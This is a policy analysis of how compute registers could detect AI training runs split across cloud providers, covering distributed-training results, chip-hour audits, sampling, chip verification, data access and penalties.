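Once providers can recognise likely training, somebody has to combine their results. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a rule for doing this. "Structuring" is a banking term for breaking up a payment to avoid having it reported.

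Under the rule, the provider first checks each workload separately, comparing its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its servers with a threshold for each. A workload that passes all three thresholds counts as training, and one that passes one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10^24, so that the rule covers pieces as small as a hundredth of the run.

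The second stage works through all of a customer's possible training, whichever accounts and providers it used:

1. Add up the workloads that follow one another.
2. Add up the workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
3. Add up combinations of the two.
4. Inspect the customer if any total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed passes a second limit.

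The speed limit is meant to catch a run early. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that any run below it would take three or four years, by which time other developers would have overtaken the model. For a run of 10^25 operations over three years, the limit would be about 270 H100s. A customer could therefore face inspection after renting 270 chips for a day, long before using much compute.

Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because they assume that fewer than ten providers can support the largest runs and that few companies can afford those runs. These assumptions are reasonable for a threshold of 10^26. A run of 10^25 costs about $21 million on rented H100s, and probably more than ten companies now rent out enough chips for one, so inspectors would have many more customers to question.

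Heim and colleagues make a related argument that splitting is impractical. If the threshold is just above the size of today's largest models, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten providers to stay below it at each. But a run only slightly above the threshold needs just two providers. With a threshold of 10^25, far below the largest runs of 2026, the difficulty of finding providers gives little protection against splitting.

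### Ten sites with 758 chips each

Suppose a company rents 758 H100s at each of ten data centres, all with different owners. Each rental comes to about 12 million TPP, the US limit and the boundary between low-detail and full records in the design described earlier. Together the sites could perform

7,580 × 24 × 1.425 × 10^18 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 operations a day.

The sites together would reach 10^25 operations in about 39 days if they could train as efficiently as a single cluster, compared with 386 days for one site alone.

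| | One site's record | Ten records combined |
|---|---|---|
| H100s held | 758 | 7,580 |
| Combined TPP | 12 million | 120 million |
| Chip-hours after 39 days | 0.7 million | 7.1 million |
| Operations possible in 39 days | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Cost at $2.95 an hour | $2.1 million | $21 million |
| Timing | One start date | Ten rentals that overlap for 39 days |
| Provider's data on traffic | Some data leaves the site | The ten sites exchange data with one another |

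Each record by itself describes a medium-sized customer. The separate limit of 700,000 chip-hours in 90 days would trigger a full record, but a site with 758 chips reaches it only after about 38.5 days, when the run is almost finished.

If all ten providers use the same pseudonym for the renter, the register's operator can add up the rentals from the start. The second rental takes the total to 24 million TPP, so the providers would have to file full records on the day that rental begins. The operator would then have more than five weeks to find out what the company was doing.

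The combined records still wouldn't prove that the company was training one model. A company serving copies of a finished model from several sites could have the same rental records, as could a drug company running ten unrelated simulations. The operator could ask each provider how it classified the workload and whether its cluster exchanged data with the other nine. If all ten clusters appeared to be training and exchanged data at the same regular times, that would be strong evidence of a joint run.

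Connecting rentals to one training run is much harder if ten companies with no known common owner rent the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that anyone checking an international agreement should assume that one actor may be coordinating many apparently separate cloud customers. The operator could look for new companies that place similar orders for the same dates and send traffic between their clusters. Many honest customers also order standard quantities starting on the first of the month, so a match on size and date alone is weak evidence of coordination.

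### Whether joint training makes sites "linked"

The US rule of November 2026 counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share work and data as a unified whole. If the company in the example has a Chinese parent, it matters whether the ten sites are linked in this sense. Together they supply ten times the limit, but each would be under it with one chip fewer if the sites were counted separately.

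Joint training resembles the description in some ways. The sites share the work of one run, and each keeps its copy of the model in sync with the others. If one operator owned all ten sites and connected them over its own network for this purpose, officials would have a good case for counting them together.

The case is weaker when ten independent operators each rent out one cluster and the renter's software connects the sites over the internet. The operators may not know of one another. The description seems to concern how data centres are built and run, and it would be odd if a customer could link two competitors' buildings by starting a program. The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter knows, and an exporter that supplies one site would have little reason to know about the other nine. The Bureau of Industry and Security could settle the question in the final rule, for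 example by counting all the computing power that one customer and its parent rent, wherever it is.

### How well training works across distant sites

The ten-site example is realistic only if distant clusters can train a model together without losing most of their speed. In an ordinary run, chips exchange results after every step over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. Internet connections are far slower, so in newer methods each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then compresses its changes and sends them to be combined with those from the other sites.

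When Seferis and Fist assessed these methods, they could cite tests only on models of up to a billion parameters, trained on four servers with eight H100s each. They doubted the approach would work for the largest models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reviews later results. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters using about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The machines spent 94.5% of the time computing, so communication slowed them only slightly. Compression made the updates 146 times smaller with almost no loss of quality, and the model matched Meta's Llama 2 70B after training on much less text.

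Covenant-72B's compute equals about 340,000 H100 chip-hours by the usual conversion. That is a twentieth of a 10^25-operation run and less than half of the 700,000 chip-hours that would require a full record.

Larger runs would probably lose more. Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and combining their changes loses some of what each has learned. This loss grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. Rahman used a simulator to estimate that a run of 10^25 operations over connections of 100 megabits per second would cost about three times as much as the same run in one cluster. At that efficiency, the ten sites would need about 116 days instead of 39. Data centres usually have much faster connections, so their loss should be smaller.

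The simulator relies on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, so its results for much larger runs are uncertain. Even a threefold loss would let the company finish within four months, while each site's record would show only a medium-sized customer.

Honest developers also have reasons to train across sites, such as avoiding the limits of local power grids. Rahman cites Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged it technically feasible to do this by connecting 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Measuring each site separately, as a per-site limit requires, would understate the size of such a run too.

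A limit on each site can therefore control how much compute a customer has in one building, but not how large a model the customer trains. Lowering the limit raises the number of sites a run needs only in proportion. At a tenth of the US limit, about 76 H100s, the same run would need 100 sites, and the register would have to record many more small customers.

These results also weaken part of Seferis and Fist's rule, which adds up simultaneous workloads only if they exchange enough data. They reasoned that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave exchanges large and regular enough for providers to notice, and named training with almost no communication as the one case their rule would miss. At two bytes per parameter, a full update for a model of Covenant-72B's size is about 145 gigabytes. Compressed by a factor of 146, it is about one gigabyte, an ordinary amount of traffic for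 a cloud customer. A register should therefore add up all the compute that a renter and its parent hold, and use traffic between the sites as supporting evidence.

Rahman similarly concludes that capping internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic would probably achieve little, and that chip registries are more promising. A run spread over many sites wastes compute, so it needs more chips than a centralized run and is harder to carry out with untracked chips. Rahman would combine registries with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and limits that count the chips' memory as well as their speed.

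### Developer reports, provider totals and advance registration

Only the developer knows for certain which rentals contributed to which model. The EU relies on this knowledge when it requires developers to report models above 10^25 operations. In its report, a developer can separate the main run from experiments and include both owned and rented chips. But a developer with something to hide may not report at all, and one that does report may do so late. A developer that waited until it passed the threshold on day 39 and then used the full two weeks allowed would notify the European Commission on day 53, when the model might already be in use.

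Totals across providers don't depend on the developer's cooperation, and they would reveal the ten rentals in the example at once. But they include chips used for any purpose, so a company that uses 7,580 H100s to serve a chatbot has the same total as one that trains a model on them. Totals also tend to miss changes of use at the largest developers, because no new rental appears in the register when a company such as OpenAI starts a training run on chips it already rents under a long contract.

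Advance registration would fill that gap. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse access to a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government of its training run. A register could build on this by giving each run a number:

1. Before training starts, the developer registers the planned compute, the dates and the providers it will use, and receives a run number.
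2. Each provider adds the number to its rental record.
3. The register adds up the chip-hours under that number and compares them with the plan.
4. A renter whose total passes the threshold, but who has registered no run, has to state what else the chips are doing.

For the ten-site run, the plan would list ten rentals and about 7 million H100 chip-hours. If the records under the plan's number totaled 9 million chip-hours, the operator would ask why. If the company claimed to be serving a chatbot, each provider could check that claim against its own data, which is easier than guessing the purpose.

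Registration has drawbacks. Developers don't know exactly how large a run will be, and they often stop a run that goes badly or extend one that goes well, so they should be able to register a range and amend it later. Experiments are harder to register, because together they can use more compute than the final run. A developer could register them under a single general number, provided no single experiment passed the threshold. The plans would also be valuable to competitors, since they reveal when a new model is coming and roughly how large it will be.

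A dishonest developer could still register a small run and carry out a large one, or describe training as something else. But this would be a specific false statement, which providers' data could contradict and a court could punish. A system that used only totals would not require any statement from the developer.

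## Checking the records and deciding who may see them

Providers and renters supply nearly all the information in the register, and either may have a reason to falsify it. A provider might omit a customer who wants to stay hidden, or record its own training run as somebody else's rental. Auditors can catch some of this by checking that the recorded hours add up, because every chip must be in use, idle or under repair in every hour of the month.

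### Accounting for every chip-hour

The number of chips a provider has, multiplied by the hours in a month, should equal the chip-hours of its recorded rentals, internal use, idle time and maintenance combined. Suppose a provider has 10,000 H100s, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month of 720 hours. The provider accounts for them as follows.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Rentals with their own records | 5,100,000 |
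| Smaller rentals, reported only as totals | 600,000 |
| Provider's own use | 350,000 |
| Idle | 500,000 |
| Maintenance | 150,000 |
| **Accounted for** | **6,700,000** |
| **Missing** | **500,000** |

The missing chip-hours equal about 694 chips working all month. By the usual conversion, those chips could have performed about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of a 10^25-operation training run. The gap may have an innocent explanation. For example, 1,389 of the chips arriving halfway through the month would explain all of it, so auditors should first ask for delivery dates and repair logs.

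A provider could also falsify its records to make the totals match. It could label a hidden training run as idle time, so auditors should compare the idle hours with electricity use, though power readings give only a rough picture. Or it could leave chips out of its count. If it declared 9,306 chips instead of 10,000, the expected total would fall to 6.7 million chip-hours and the gap would disappear. The number of chips therefore has to come from somebody else, such as the manufacturer and the buyers who confirmed each sale.

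*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a similar check that the United States could introduce within about a year. Twice a year, a cloud provider would add up the compute it had supplied each customer, compare the total with the hours billed and report the results to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. This would expose a customer whose bills and usage disagree, but not a training run that the provider carried out for itself without billing anyone. Finding that run requires comparing the totals with the provider's whole stock of chips.

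Auditors can't pursue every small discrepancy, but a tolerance set as a percentage would be too generous to large providers. One per cent of a million H100s is 10,000 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in a month. A fixed tolerance would be safer, for example the 700,000 chip-hours in 90 days that trigger a full record in the design described earlier. For a provider with a million chips, that is about 0.03% of the chip-hours available in that period, so the largest providers would need very exact logs.

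### Checking a random sample

Auditors have to check the names in the records separately, because the totals can balance even when the names are wrong. They do this by comparing individual records with contracts, payments and login data, and by contacting some of the renters. They can't check every record this way, but they can learn a lot from a random sample.

If 1% of records are false, a randomly chosen record is correct with probability 0.99. The probability that 300 independent checks all find correct records is

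0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so auditors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **The provider can't predict or influence the choice.** A provider that knows which records auditors will examine can repair them first.
- **A check always exposes a false record.** If each check exposes only half of them, the chance falls to 78%, and auditors need about 600 checks to restore it to 95%.
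- **The checks are independent.** Suppose auditors visit ten of a hundred equally large data centres and check 30 records at each. If one data centre holds all the false records, they have only a 10% chance of visiting it.
- **At least 1% of records are false.** If there is one false record among 10,000, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it.

The last assumption matters most, because one false record could hide an entire training run. Auditors can improve their chances by randomly sampling chip-hours instead of records, which makes larger rentals more likely to be picked. If a false record covers 500,000 of a provider's 7.2 million chip-hours, auditors who sample 42 chip-hours have a 95% chance of finding it.

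In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed randomly sampling the chips themselves. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The chip's owner would keep a full account of each training run, and inspectors would test whether the training it described could have produced the fingerprints. They would also check each sampled chip's serial number and look for signs of tampering. To detect a forbidden run, they would need to find only one of the chips used in it.

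For example, an owner with 100,000 H100s might use some of them for a 30-day run of about 10^25 operations. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, the run needs about 3.8% of them. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one during the run, so about 3.6% of the owner's chips hold evidence. Inspecting 63 random chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that does.

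Shavit also estimated the staff needed to find such a run anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips that were each three times as fast as an H100. The search would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 the world had roughly half the computing power Shavit assumed.

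Renting makes sampling harder, because a developer can use a few chips from each of many owners. Shavit considered the similar problem of several owners secretly contributing to one run, and suggested sampling all their chips as if they belonged to a single owner. A fingerprint also doesn't show who was renting the chip when the fingerprint was saved. Providers would have to log which customer had which machine, even for short rentals where the register holds only the chip model and quantity.

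### Evidence from the chips

The chips in today's data centres don't save Shavit's fingerprints, but some can already supply simpler evidence.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identifier | The provider has the chip it declared | Available on Nvidia's newer chips |
| Location check | The chip is in roughly the right place | Prototypes; Nvidia is developing a version |
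| Tamper-resistant usage log | How much the chip has worked | Needs years of development |
| Physical inspection | The chips exist and work | Available now |

An auditor confirms a signed identifier by sending the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A copied serial number alone can't produce a valid signature. Nvidia offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that lists an operator's chips, measures their use and runs signed integrity checks every day. The service is voluntary and reports to its users rather than to a regulator. The signed checks work on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation but not on the H100.

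Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An attacker can add delay to disguise a chip's position, or use an unusually fast connection to make it seem closer.

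Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly effective, although their ratings are based on judgment, not tests. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It finds that location checks would produce useful leads at a feasible cost, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. A location check, like Megaspeed's census of its GPUs, can't show who is using a chip.

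Companies disagree about how soon location checks could work. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November 2026 for inclusion in its annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

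Usage logs would help most with rentals, because auditors could compare them with the recorded chip-hours. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari points out that Nvidia designed these counters for debugging and that software can reach them, so an operator could falsify the results. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, describe a separate processor in a tamper-evident case that would keep trustworthy logs. They estimate that chips with this hardware built in would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started now, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could detach it more easily.

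Physical inspections are available now, but companies can deceive the inspectors. According to a 2026 US indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro shipped servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with the right labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore arrive with little notice, choose which machines to check and switch them on. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill's "periodic" audits might give companies time to move evidence.

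Alternatively, officials could pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald think this would cause little disruption because data centres already replace failed chips. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

People may be the best source of evidence until the hardware improves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready than most technical checks. An engineer who maintains 694 chips would probably notice if the company recorded them as idle while they ran at full power.

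### Who may see the records

Jones describes four ways to share a register of chip owners. Each has different effects once the register includes renters.

| Who sees the data | Main benefit | Problem when it includes renters |
|---|---|---|
| Each state, for chips on its own territory | Governments could usually demand this information anyway | No state sees a run spread over several countries |
| All states that join a treaty | They can add up rentals across borders | Rival states learn about each other's laboratories and military contractors |
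| Approved organisations | Independent researchers can look for errors | Somebody has to choose them, and they may leak data |
| Everyone | Anyone can report a false or missing entry | Competitors and thieves see it too |

Jones prefers full publication as the starting point. It would make dangerous activity harder to hide, help researchers, build public trust and remove the need to protect the data from leaks. Jones notes that the IAEA publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors. Public records have also helped outsiders scrutinize compute deals. Analysts at Cape Fear Advisors found Anthropic's commitment to Akamai only because the two companies' filings were public.

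But a reactor's location reveals little about its owner's plans, and a list of chip owners changes slowly. Current rental records would reveal upcoming models and contract dates, which rivals and providers could exploit. A thief trying to steal a model's weights could also use the records to find the building where they are stored.

Publishing information about companies' beneficial owners also raises privacy problems. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to this information, because the rule interfered too seriously with the owners' privacy.

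Rivalry between states limits the second option. A government is unlikely to tell a rival how many chips its intelligence agencies rent. If it exempts those rentals, other treaty members can't tell whether the exemption covers routine military work or a frontier training run.

Jones's argument for publication is therefore much stronger for owners than for renters. The register could name chip owners immediately, and name large renters with their yearly totals after perhaps a year, when many of the biggest contracts are public anyway. For current rentals, it could publish only totals by country and chip model, and withhold any total that one renter dominates, since readers could work out that renter's share.

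National authorities would see current records for their own territory, but renters' names in low-detail records would be protected as described earlier. Approved researchers could analyse records on the register's own computers without taking copies away, much as researchers do with confidential US census data. The operator should also log every search, because an official who saw that a large customer was leaving a publicly traded cloud company could profit by selling the cloud company's shares.

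### Responding to a false or alarming record

A record with a mistyped date is false but harmless, while an accurate record can be alarming if it shows, for example, that a two-month-old company has rented 5,000 chips. An alarming record justifies questions, but a company shouldn't face a penalty merely for renting a lot of compute.

| Response | When it fits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Totals don't match, or a rental is unusual | Register staff |
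| Correction | The evidence contradicts an entry | Register staff, who keep the old version |
| Suspension of access | Strong evidence that a barred renter is using chips or a prohibited run is under way | A senior official, with a rapid independent review |
| Fine | Deliberate or repeated false reporting | The national regulator, with a right of appeal |
| Refusal of future chips | Serious or persistent fraud | The government that controls chip exports, with a right of appeal |

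Baker and colleagues set out similar steps for agreements between states. A standing commission of experts could first ask for clarification. Inspectors could then concentrate on the suspicious site, taking more samples or demanding more access than usual. In an extreme case, they could have the chips switched off during the investigation.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that partial penalties for ambiguous evidence would stop a state from splitting a large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. Such penalties might work between governments, but a company could reasonably object to paying part of a fine for an offence nobody had proved. For companies, repeated discrepancies could lead to more frequent audits instead.

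The penalty should fall on whoever caused the false record. If a renter gave a convincing false name, fining the provider would punish the wrong company. Being refused future chips is a serious threat to a provider, but it hardly affects a renter that never buys any. The equivalent penalty for a renter is a ban on renting, and every provider has to apply it, or the renter will switch to one that doesn't.

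Suspension can harm an innocent renter badly. A laboratory training on 3,250 H100s pays about $230,000 a day at the November price, so a mistaken one-week suspension would waste $1.6 million in rent and delay its model. If the provider gave the chips to another customer in the meantime, the laboratory might not get them back. The rules should therefore:

- let the renter save its work before the chips stop, unless the danger is immediate
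- keep the chips reserved during the review
- leave unrelated services running, such as a chatbot that the renter's customers use
- give the renter written reasons and a hearing within, say, three days, before someone independent of the register
- compensate the renter if the suspension was wrong

The register, rather than the provider, should compensate the renter if the register's mistake caused the suspension. A provider that had to pay whenever it obeyed a mistaken order would hesitate to obey any order. Appeals against fines can take longer, because the company doesn't have to pay until the appeal ends.

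### The 5% deposit

Jones proposes a refundable deposit that the chip's maker would pay. On a $40,000 chip it would be $2,000, which the owner would get back in five yearly instalments of $400. The owner would lose part of it if random checks found that the registration was wrong. If an instalment went unclaimed, officials would also know that a chip might be missing. Jones thinks this would be easier to start than a treaty, because it depends on the few companies that make the chips.

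The deposit gives owners a reason to keep track of their chips, but it is too small to deter false rental records by itself. In the example above, the deposits on the 694 unaccounted-for chips total about $1.4 million. Secretly renting out those chips for one month at $2.95 an hour each would bring in about $1.5 million. The amount at risk also shrinks as the owner receives each instalment, and it reaches zero after five years.

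If a financing company owns a provider's chips, it would lose the deposit when the provider files false records. A separate bond from the provider, covering its whole fleet, would be fairer and more effective. At $2,000 a chip, the provider with 10,000 H100s would have $20 million at stake. If the provider appealed, the register could hold the disputed money until the case ended.

### Who should run the register

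A treaty organisation, a national agency or an industry body could run the register.

| Operator | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Can compare records from all member states | Takes years to create and depends on states granting access |
| National agency | Can demand records, impose fines and go to court | Has little power over rentals abroad |
| Industry body | Knows the technology and could start soon | Can't compel outsiders and has to police the companies that fund it |

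The most ambitious proposals favour a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international registry whose auditors would arrive unannounced and compare its entries with records from chip factories, customs and cloud companies. In *Enhancing global AI governance*, the think tank CFG proposes that owners of large clusters report both the clusters and the access they give to others, so the register would include rentals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest. It would require continuous checks at declared sites, and operators would have to switch off chips if the treaty's technical body couldn't be sure how those chips were being used.

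These plans need governments to trust both the organisation and the evidence. Ansari finds that the tools most needed to verify a treaty, such as secure metering on the chip, are the least developed. Ansari also expects many states to reject any system that lets one authority disable chips remotely, because that authority would gain power over their economies. Governments would find it easier to accept a register whose operator could report violations but had no technical means of disabling chips.

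A national agency could begin with existing laws and courts, but it needs staff. The US administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security in the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave the bureau short of resources. They suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors, though no such system exists yet. Auditors would need protection from pressure by the companies they examine. For example, the agency could assign the auditors and pay them from a common fee.

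An industry body would have a similar conflict of interest. Nvidia may be able to collect more data about its chips than any government, but it would have to report its own customers. CSET recommends that an independent, government-certified organisation run the servers for location checks, and a rental register could use the same arrangement.

Starting with national registers and adding international checks later is probably the most practical course. Belfield proposes that an international agency harmonise and monitor national systems. Nuclear oversight already works in a similar way. Jones notes that states keep their own registers of nuclear material and share the data with the IAEA, which audits them.

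National registers would have to be compatible from the start. If the ten sites in the earlier example were in ten countries, the agencies could find the combined run only if they used the same pseudonym for the renter and exchanged the renter's totals. They wouldn't have to share the renter's name.
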